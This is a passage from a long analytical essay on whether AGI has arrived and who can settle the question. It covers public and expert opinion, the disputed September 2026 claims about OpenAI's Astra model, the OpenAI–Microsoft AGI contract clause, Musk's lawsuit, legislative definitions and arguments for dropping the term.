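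Timaite and Castelle cite a 2024 study by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which people talked to chatbots and then filled in a questionnaire. Some participants treated the chatbot as an agent and others didn't. Timaite and Castelle conclude that even people who share a language and a culture can differ, for various reasons, about whether to treat a chatbot as an agent.

Experience with chatbots may be one of the reasons. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults about ChatGPT. About two-thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had experiences, and people who used it more often tended to attribute more experience to it. Consciousness isn't the same as agency, and frequent users may differ from other people in other ways. Still, the finding suggests that opinion could become more accepting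 as more people use these systems, contrary to the AI effect.

Agency depends at least partly on what a system does, so treating it as only a status that people confer goes too far. It would reduce the question of whether AGI requires agency to what else people must call a system before they call it AGI. When the hospital runs its oracle in a loop, blood tests get ordered during the night whether or not anyone regards the system as an agent, and a nurse can count them in the morning. People mainly confer responsibility, and Timaite and Castelle are more convincing on that subject. They warn that a company has a reason to persuade the public that its model is an agent, because the public may then blame the model for harm instead of the company.

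### What surveys ask

Pollsters have asked related questions more often than they have asked whether AGI already exists. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. An Elon University survey in early 2025 found that 49 per cent of Americans who used language models thought the models were smarter than themselves. Taken literally, that is close to OpenAI's later description of AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans. But it is easier to agree that a chatbot is smarter than oneself than to agree that AGI has arrived, because a respondent may mean only that the chatbot contains more knowledge, as a reference book does.

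Researchers were more doubtful. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. These respondents presumably didn't think AGI already existed, but they were judging the systems of early 2025, which were much weaker than Astra.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, resolves its question about AGI according to whether most members of its panel of AI experts agree that AGI exists. Under the definition it gives them, an AI must do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition does not require physical abilities, but it may require agency, because panellists would have to decide whether a system that only gives a manager perfect advice is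 doing the manager's job.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the institute's latest results, from a survey of the panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100. Assuming that they do, the median date for agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. An expert who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40 per cent, which is half of 80 per cent.

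Such a question avoids long arguments about whether it has resolved, but the answers combine a forecast of when the technology will exist with a forecast of when experts will acknowledge it. If an expert thinks that a system meeting the definition will exist in 2040 but that her colleagues will refuse to admit it until 2055, she should answer 2055. Anyone who reads that date as her forecast for the technology will think she expects slower progress than she does, and the error would be larger if the AI effect were strong among the panellists.

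### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman told Stratechery, in an interview recorded before Astra's announcement, that OpenAI had at first imagined a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He called AGI blurry and said that people have their own definitions of it. But he also said that the world was in the AGI era. Like Turing, he was in effect forecasting opinion when he said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would probably "cross most people's AGI threshold".

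In response to the interviewer's suggestion about learning, Brockman said it didn't matter whether a system stored its memories in the model or on a scratchpad, so long as it learned from people and adapted to their needs. By that reasoning, a notebook would count as memory for the hospital oracle.

Brockman went further at the launch on 3 September. According to Live Science, he said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. The AGI Society quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* (2026) reports that he ended by welcoming his audience to the AGI era, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. According to Information Age, he also stressed Astra's ability to operate a person's computer, filling in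 forms and moving through spreadsheets and web pages.

The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation called Astra's results meaningful progress but said it would not call the model AGI. It explained that its games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules and goals, while the real world is more complicated and open-ended. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and a system's ability to improve itself.

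Gary Marcus also responded on 3 September, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the model impressive and was pleased that it seemed to build explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had promoted for years. He said the key question was how robust this ability was, and predicted many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts, but not skeptics, had been given an early look at Astra. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

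On 6 September, Jensen Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived". Yet he had recently described the term as effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. He had made the claim once before that year, in March, when he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, observed at the time that nobody could agree on what the claim meant.

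Marcus answered within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Diario TI reports that he now thought Astra might meet one or two of his ten criteria, a softer position than he had taken on 3 September. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports him as saying that Astra still fell short of the usual definitions of AGI, despite real advances in areas such as programming.

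Two Australian researchers gave Information Age different reasons for doubt. Toby Walsh said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and it can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought the claim was premature because no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge it against. She also asked which humans OpenAI meant by "smarter than humans", at what tasks, and with which tools.

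### Who had something to sell

Brockman's company sells access to Astra, and Huang's sells the chips that OpenAI trained it on. Huang's post mentioned more than 100,000 of those chips, with another 400,000 to come. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) contrasts his post with a call on the same day from OpenAI's own chief scientist for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. OpenAI could also now use the term with fewer consequences, since its agreement with Microsoft no longer depended on a definition of AGI.

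A claim isn't false just because the person making it benefits from being believed. The critics have interests too, though smaller ones. Marcus has a public reputation as a skeptic and a bet to win, and a foundation that measures the distance to AGI would have less to do if AGI had arrived. But the two executives offered no definition or test that others could check, so people had little basis for judging their claims except their authority. Their commercial interest therefore matters more than it would if they had given a detailed argument.

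Financial markets reflect opinions that people have staked money on. If people expected AI to make them much richer within a few years, they would have less reason to save now and companies would want to borrow more to invest, so interest rates after inflation should rise. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) uses this argument to explain why the market seemed not to react to Huang's announcement. The argument is a useful check on predictions of explosive growth but a poor test of whether a system is AGI, because a system could match people at most cognitive tasks and still take decades to change the economy.

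### What the critics thought was missing

Most of the critics didn't object that Astra lacked agency.

| Critic | Main objection | About agency? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | The games are closed and simple, unlike the real world | No |
| Marcus | No definition; unproven robustness; too few of the ten tasks done | No |
| Walsh | Astra probably fails at some things that children can do | No |
| Rebecca Johnson | No stable definition or measure of AGI | No |
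| Buck | Astra can't want anything or refuse | Yes |

The exception is *Money for nothing* (Buck, 2026), a humorous column that Buck says he wrote "with Claude Opus 4.8". He compares Astra with a toddler who escapes from a high chair when the vegetables arrive. The toddler chooses a goal, makes a plan and carries it out against larger opponents. He argues that general intelligence implies agency, and that a mind that can't want or refuse is only "general labour". Agency in turn implies interests, which would raise questions about rights and pay. He says nobody at any AI company is considering such questions, and infers that the companies don't believe their own claim.

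Some of this is factually wrong. Anthropic has had a research program on the welfare of its models since 2025, and chatbots often refuse requests. Buck could reply that chatbots refuse because their developers trained them to, and that he means refusing for reasons of one's own. But that requires the strongest grade of agency, setting one's own goals, and he would need to argue that intelligence requires it too. An executive would have no reason to offer a system a salary if they believed it could be generally intelligent without wanting anything.

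It isn't surprising that the other critics left agency out, because Astra has a good deal of it in the weaker senses. According to Expansión, it can carry out work from beginning to end, making decisions and using tools along the way, rather than just answering questions. The September debate therefore didn't test how people would react to a non-agentic candidate.

Brockman thought Astra's control of a computer was important, and Huang had pointed to AI agents in March. David Wood, who chairs the group London Futurists, told Live Science that Astra marked a shift from answering questions to pursuing complex goals. If the people most willing to announce AGI are impressed by systems that act, an oracle with the same knowledge would probably be less readily accepted as AGI. That would reflect what impresses people, and wouldn't show that the oracle was less intelligent.

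### Where opinion stood by December

Later models didn't bring agreement. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick reviewed a newer Anthropic model in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Unlike Huang, he defined AGI, as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. He admitted that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs.

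Mollick then gave the model hard assignments, including launching a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time each month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water systems local governments were planning to build. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick judged the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because in many tasks it still fell well behind people in important ways. He was impressed mostly by what it did with very little supervision, so he was partly testing agency.

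By late November, some of the argument had moved on to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture. Two days later Elon Musk, who has large investments in AI, wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that his post didn't identify the model he meant or give specific evidence.

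Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot could do what an untrained eight-year-old can, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports. One commenter answered that the teenager had already had 17 years of training. LeCun's objection concerned physical skill and learning speed, so again a leading critic did not cite a lack of goals.

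By December, opinion was still divided on whether Astra or any later model was AGI. Some executives and a consultancy said yes, Mollick said almost, and several prominent researchers said no or thought the question too vague to answer. NDTV reported that neither AGI nor superintelligence had an agreed threshold.

### Whether everyone could be wrong

Even if opinion had settled, it might still be mistaken. For decades most geologists wrongly rejected the idea that continents drift. Someone who thinks that being AGI is a fact about a machine will say that experts can be just as wrong about machines, and that the public can be wrong even more easily, with ELIZA's score as a small example.

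Defenders of the bolder view answer that people invented the term AGI rather than discovering a natural substance, and that a term means whatever competent speakers use it to mean. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that in a large class of cases, though not all, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. On this view, if everyone who understood the hospital oracle called it AGI, there would seem to be no hidden property they could have missed.

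Both sides have a point, because usage can settle what a word means without settling what it applies to. English speakers decide that "vegetarian" soup contains no meat, but everyone in a restaurant can agree that a soup is vegetarian and be wrong if the cook used beef stock. Similarly, the hospital's staff might all call the oracle AGI because they assume it remembers their patients. When a doctor finds that she has to enter the whole case again, she and her colleagues may stop calling it AGI.

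Suppose instead that the staff know exactly what the oracle can and can't do, and still call it AGI. It is much harder to say what they could be wrong about. If they used to think that AGI had to have a memory, they may have changed what they mean by the word, but that wouldn't make the oracle any more capable.

The disagreements of September 2026 divide in the same way, into claims about the machine and questions about what the word means. Walsh claims that an eight-year-old can do trivial things that Astra can't. Someone can test that, and agreement wouldn't make it true or false. Rebecca Johnson asks which humans a system must outperform. Because that question is about the word, agreement could settle it, and it's difficult to see what else would.

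It is still unsettled whose use of the term counts. According to the standfirst of Musser's article in Scientific American, AGI was once confined to technical papers and its meaning "has slipped". If meaning simply followed use, a company could change what the term means, and eventually make its claim true, by repeating the claim often enough to a large audience without improving the product. Turing's phrase offers some protection against this because he was describing a time when people could call a machine intelligent without expecting anyone to contradict them, whereas Huang's post was contradicted the same day.

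## Contracts, courts and laws as judges of AGI

Critics could contradict Huang because he had no authority to settle the matter. If two companies had instead agreed to let a panel decide whether Astra was AGI, they would have had to obey its ruling even if Marcus called it foolish.

The philosopher John Searle explained how rulings can have this effect in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). Some facts hold whatever anyone thinks, such as that there is snow near the summit of Mount Everest. *Institutional facts* hold only because people accept rules that give something a status, and those rules often authorize a particular body to confer it. A surgeon has a license because a medical board granted her one. The board doesn't determine whether she can remove an appendix safely, and it might license someone who can't.

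"AGI" could be a status that an authority grants, like "licensed surgeon". The argument for this is that obligations need a date, and someone to decide when it has come, even while the theory is unsettled. Philosophers still dispute when a person dies, but a transplant team needs to know when it may remove organs. Most American states have therefore adopted a legal definition that counts a person as dead once the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, even if a machine keeps the heart beating. A doctor applies this definition and records the time of death.

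### A license that stopped at AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft made the best-known attempt to attach obligations to AGI. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, would become the preferred partner for commercializing any OpenAI technology short of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which described licensing some "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. AGI was therefore the limit of what Microsoft could buy. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, this limit was meant to keep Microsoft from misusing the technology.

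In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI described AGI as a system that could master a field of study as well as a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The hospital oracle would probably fit that description, but the contract defined AGI differently. The public first saw the contract's definition when the agreement became an exhibit in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", nearly the same wording as OpenAI's charter.

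OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. According to monkfrom.earth, a personal blog, a declaration by the board would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights. The board was well placed to know what OpenAI's systems could do, but it also governed OpenAI, and its decision could free the company from obligations to Microsoft.

Under the contract's definition, the oracle would probably not be AGI, however good its advice, because it has almost no autonomy. Microsoft could have licensed it as pre-AGI technology and written a program to run it in a loop, as the hospital did. The combined system might well have been highly autonomous. The two companies could have argued for years about whether Microsoft now had an AGI it had no right to use, or only a licensed oracle and a program of its own.

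### A test based on profit

In December 2024, The Information reported a second test, from an unpublished agreement the companies had made the year before. According to the summary Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The report relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors, and it didn't make clear how this test fitted with the definition in the 2019 contract. Tech Trenches argues that one test didn't cleanly replace the other, since the charter's wording never changed.

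The reported wording left room for dispute. Heise describes the threshold as profit that a model *generates*, while the summary quoted by Willison refers to the *ability* to generate it. Suppose that 10,000 hospitals use the oracle and OpenAI makes a profit of $1 million a year from each, for a total of $100 billion after ten years. If only profit already earned counts, the oracle becomes AGI in its tenth year without having changed. If the ability to earn it is enough, the oracle may have been AGI from the start, but someone would have to forecast ten years of sales to establish that.

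The profit test doesn't measure agency, so the oracle and an autonomous agent would get the same result if they earned the same amount. It doesn't measure generality either, since Apple makes roughly $100 billion in profit every year, mostly by selling phones and related services. OpenAI's oracle could also fail the test because of competition, if another company sold an equally good one at half the price and kept OpenAI's profits below the threshold.

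The test makes more sense as a way to protect investors. It would have kept Microsoft's rights in place until OpenAI could pay its early backers in full, and accountants can check profits more easily than intelligence. OpenAI was also far from the threshold. It expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, according to heise.

### The expert panel

In 2025, according to OODAloop's summary of a press report, OpenAI executives, including Altman, thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft wanted the clause removed. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called a contractual dispute almost inevitable because the agreement was opaque and the sums at stake were so large.

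OpenAI (2025) announced a compromise in October of that year. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration. The companies published what depended on it:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to selling access to its models through the Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
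- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even for models created after AGI.

The last of these terms made the ruling less important, because Microsoft would no longer lose the models themselves. The panel also ended OpenAI's sole power to decide, which had been the most obvious unfairness. But it could only check a declaration, so if OpenAI had not declared a system that met the definition, the panel could not have started a review under the published procedure.

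The announcement didn't name the panel's members or explain who would choose them or what standard they would apply. The journalist Alex Heath wrote in Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* that the arrangement had seemed like "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit". When OpenAI announced new funding and partners on 27 February 2026, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they didn't give the definition.

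If the panel had used the 2019 wording, it would have had to decide what "highly autonomous" required and whether it was judging the oracle alone or the oracle with a program around it. Under the October terms, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, compute thresholds would apply to its models. These thresholds were well above what developers had used to train the leading models of the time. A program that repeatedly queried the oracle would add almost nothing to its training compute, so such thresholds would be a poor way to detect an oracle turning into an agent.

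### From AGI to calendar dates

The panel never had a declaration to verify. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap on the overall amount. The payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep a license to models and products through 2032, but the license would no longer be exclusive. The announcement didn't state the cap, which The Information put at $38 billion, according to GeekWire.

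The announcement also didn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Foley (2026) read it the same way in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) added that there was no longer a panel, or any formal duty for OpenAI to say whether it had reached AGI. Brockman confirmed in September that no contractual trigger remained, as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

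| Terms | Test for AGI | Who would decide | What the companies published | Would the oracle pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Highly autonomous, and better than humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | The limit to "pre-AGI" technology and a different description of AGI; the contract's definition came out in the lawsuit | Probably not, for lack of autonomy |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Unclear | Nothing about this test | Yes, if it could earn enough |
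| October 2025 | A contractual definition that the announcement didn't state | OpenAI, then an expert panel | The procedure and its consequences | Depends on the definition |
| April 2026 | None | Nobody | The main terms, but not the cap | The question no longer arises |

The companies dropped the test for a commercial reason, not because they had learned something about intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might break the existing contract.

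This history weakens the case for institutional rulings on AGI. The companies needed to know when their obligations would end, and the fixed dates of 2030 and 2032 meet that need without anyone having to judge whether a machine is AGI. The original limit was partly meant to protect people against a powerful system that arrives early, which a fixed date can't do, but the companies evidently preferred the certainty.

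### Musk asks a court

OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, who had fallen out with the company's leaders, sued OpenAI in San Francisco at the end of February 2024, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach of contract* (2024) reported. He asked the court for a ruling that OpenAI's board had not made: "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", as quoted in Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. He argued that GPT-4 would fall outside Microsoft's license if the court agreed.

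OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent", according to Fortune (2024). Siegler said at the time that a jury might in effect have to define AGI if the case went to trial, and that the jurors would presumably know very little about the technology. Juries decide other technical questions, such as whether a surgeon was negligent, with the help of expert witnesses, who can usually appeal to an accepted standard of care. Experts on AI had no such standard for AGI.

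No court ruled on the request. Musk dropped the first suit and refiled in federal court a few months later, as SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) notes. LawInc's *Musk vs. Altman* lists the possibility that OpenAI's latest systems constitute AGI among the stakes of the new case. In its April 2025 filing, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4 as a breakthrough "on the path to AGI", which implies the model had not reached it.

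After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took about two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury didn't rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

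Even if Musk had filed earlier, the court might still not have ruled on AGI. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the remaining questions were whether OpenAI's founders had misappropriated Musk's donations and broken their promises to him. Bloomberg Law reported that the case was heading to appeal with its core claims untested. A successful appeal could revive those claims, but GPT-4's status is unlikely to become central again.

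### What lawmakers define instead

A legislature could define AGI in advance so that courts and panels didn't have to. At least one American bill has tried. *S. 2604*, which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in the U.S. Congress in July 2025, would have set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Department of Defense. It defined AGI as systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks. The definition doesn't mention autonomy, a body or profit, so the oracle would almost certainly qualify. Because the definition requires only "potential", a system might meet it before matching human intelligence.

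Congress created a similar committee that December in its annual defense policy act, but left out the definition and changed the name. Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* describes an earlier version that kept "Artificial General Intelligence" in the title, while DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that the compromise text called the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The enacted text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), uses the term AGI four times but never defines it. For "artificial intelligence", it uses the definition in the defense policy act for fiscal year 2019, which lists several alternatives. Only one of them mentions software agents and embodied robots, so a system can be AI under that act without being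 an agent.

Leaving AGI undefined does little harm here, because nobody's rights depend on whether a system is AGI. The committee only has to study the technology, plan for it and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed or had met, and note that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Proposals for the next defense act also use the term. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists one that would add an assessment of China's progress toward AGI to a yearly report on China's military.

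No statute in force appears to define AGI, and the main laws on the most capable AI systems rely instead on thresholds for training computation or revenue. California's 2025 law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York has passed a similar law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training ends, and accountants should agree on its revenue.

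Such laws would cover the oracle as readily as an agent trained with the same amount of computing. Agency can still matter for a model below the computing threshold, because the European Commission may designate such a model too, and the criteria it can consider include the model's level of autonomy and access to tools. Neither is required, so a legislator can take account of agency without deciding whether general intelligence needs it.

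Compute thresholds also have a weakness, since a better training method may produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. Basumallik and colleagues write that when Congress puts standards for military AI into law, they can quickly become outdated and are then difficult to adjust. A statutory definition of AGI from 2020 would have the same problem, and judges would have to keep applying it until Congress changed it.

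### What a ruling shows about a machine

In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruits or vegetables, because importers paid a tax only on vegetables. The judges accepted that a tomato is botanically a fruit, but ruled that it was a vegetable for tax purposes because people usually eat tomatoes with dinner rather than as dessert.

A ruling on AGI would be similar if it depended mainly on what the parties had meant by the word. The oracle could be AGI under the Senate bill's definition but not under the 2019 contract, and both rulings would be correct. The companies could also change the answer by signing a new agreement, but the April 2026 announcement did not make OpenAI's models any more or less intelligent.

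Some rulings depend on facts about the machine, and a panel can get those facts wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared judges to the official scorer of a game in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The scorer's decision is final, but the game still has a scoring rule, and a scorer who misapplies it has made a mistake even though the decision stands. If a panel wrongly found that the oracle outperformed people at most economically valuable work, the payments would stop, even though the oracle still couldn't do tasks such as putting in a drip.

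If the court had granted Musk's request in 2024, Microsoft might have lost its rights to GPT-4. The ruling would still have been binding in 2025, when Hendrycks, Song and their co-authors gave GPT-4 27 per cent on their test of ten abilities. That score wouldn't have shown that the judge misread the contract, because the contract defined AGI differently. But few researchers would have taken the ruling as evidence that GPT-4 was generally intelligent.

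A ruling is better evidence when the people who make it have examined the system closely. A panel with months of access to a model, no stake in the outcome and a duty to publish its reasons could discover much that outsiders don't know. However, readers would learn most of this from the published tests and reasons, and could accept them while rejecting the panel's definition of AGI. A court is less suited to this because it relies mostly on what the two sides choose to present. If Musk had lost on the merits, that might have meant only that he had failed to prove his case.

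## The view that the label AGI should be split up or dropped

After OpenAI and Microsoft put calendar dates in their contract, they no longer needed anyone to decide whether AGI had been achieved. Some researchers think everyone else could do without the term too. A few deny that general intelligence exists, in which case no machine could have it. Others say only that using the term does more harm than good, a view they could hold even if they accepted that AGI already exists.

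### Whether general intelligence exists

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how children learn, told Scientific American that there is no general intelligence, "artificial or natural". She thinks different problems call for different abilities, which interfere with each other. UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking* describes her main example, the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Exploiting means setting a goal, making a plan and acting on it, while exploring means searching widely to find out what is true. Young children's minds change quickly, which makes them good at exploring but bad at planning. Adults are better at exploiting. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission versus truth*, people in old age turn to caring for others and passing on their culture.

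If Gopnik is right, there is no single quantity of intelligence in which a machine could match a person. It would also be odd to ask whether general intelligence requires agency, because pursuing a goal with a plan would be just one kind of intelligence. A four-year-old has little of that kind but learns superbly. The hospital oracle would most resemble an old doctor who passes on what she knows.

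Many psychologists believe in a general factor behind people's test scores, though critics reply that the tests reflect what a culture happens to teach. But AGI doesn't depend on the outcome of that dispute, since most definitions require a wide range of abilities, not a single source for them. Decathletes, for example, do well at both sprinting and shot-putting, even though the two make conflicting demands on the body. In *My Conversation with Alison Gopnik* (Cowen, 2025), Gopnik compared general intelligence to life and consciousness, as lay ideas about how people work. The comparison with life doesn't help her much, because bacteria are alive and stones aren't, even though biologists found no single life force.

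Yann LeCun objects to the label AGI because he thinks human generality is an illusion, as The Decoder reported in December 2025 in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In his view, people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through the possible moves. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can easily beat him. People don't notice such limits because they rarely think about problems they can't grasp.

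The paper also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. A method does well when it suits the problems it is used on, so a system that spreads its effort across all problems should do worse than specialized systems.

This argument works against a machine that excels at everything, but hardly anyone requires that of AGI. A general practitioner can't remove a brain tumor or fly a plane, but she is still general within medicine, and a machine could be general within the range of things people do. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are quibbling over a word, and answer that words matter a great deal when they name the goal of a whole field. That may be a reason to choose a better word, but it doesn't show that the thing it names doesn't exist.

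### Why the word might do harm

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues against making AGI the field's guiding goal and describes six "traps" that it says the word makes worse. The paper doesn't define AGI or argue that AGI is impossible.

One problem with the label AGI is that people who use it assume they share a goal. Another is bad science, because when a goal is vague, almost any result can count afterwards as progress toward it. People defining AGI can also present political or ethical choices as technical ones, and which goal prevails can depend on money or luck. Developers can put off hard decisions by promising generality. A company that sells a hospital a "general" system, for instance, may never say whether it has tested the system on drug doses for children. Finally, the people a system will affect, and experts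 from other fields, have little say in what researchers aim for.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals and having a wider group of people help choose them. They concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps. But they think AGI appeals as a goal largely because people want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think people attach so many hopes and fears to the words "general" and "intelligence" that even a careful definition would not keep out hype.

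Their case about research goals is persuasive, but it relies on examples and doesn't measure how much of the trouble the word "AGI" causes. Most of the traps also exist in AI research that never mentions AGI. They suggest that if the field insists on one overall goal, it should be supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant that an improved version of OpenAI's o3 model would arguably be AGI, but they say nothing would follow from that. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose success was obvious to everyone and whose effects were immediate. AI changes the economy only as people adopt it, and adopting electricity and computers took decades.

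They also find a flaw in each of three ways to define AGI. A definition based on effects, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, depends as much on the world as on the machine. For example, whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients. A definition based on how a system works inside is hard to check. A definition based on test results encourages developers to build systems that pass the tests without being useful.

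Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's declaration of AGI has no implications for how businesses should plan. When they wrote that, it was wrong about at least one business, because Microsoft could still have lost valuable rights if OpenAI declared AGI. Their conclusion fits the events of September 2026 much better. Two executives announced AGI that month, and no known contract or law depended on whether they were right.

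Their argument also relies on a forecast that adoption will stay slow. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, crossing some threshold could matter enormously. They accept this possibility and recommend early-warning systems for it, but point out that a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or the reverse.

### Banning the word to see what is left

A method from philosophy can show how much of a dispute about AGI is about machines and how much is about the word. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) begins with William James's puzzle about whether a man goes around a squirrel. The man walks around a tree while the squirrel, on the trunk, keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. He goes around the squirrel in the sense that he passes to its north, east, south and west, but not in the sense of getting behind it. Once people distinguish these two meanings of "go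 around", they have nothing left to disagree about.

Meanings are often harder to separate than that, so Chalmers proposes a method that doesn't require definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and whose truth or falsity would settle the original dispute between reasonable people.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably only about the word.

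People who are barred from using the word "murderer" can still disagree about whether a man stabbed the victim, but people who agree about Pluto's size and orbit may have nothing left to dispute once they can't use the word "planet".

Dropping the word "AGI" would end only some disputes. The hospital's two directors agree about how the oracle did on both of their tests, so they would have nothing left to dispute. Toby Walsh and someone who thinks Astra is AGI may still disagree about whether Astra can do everything an eight-year-old can. Roli and colleagues would still disagree with most AI researchers about whether a program can improvise.

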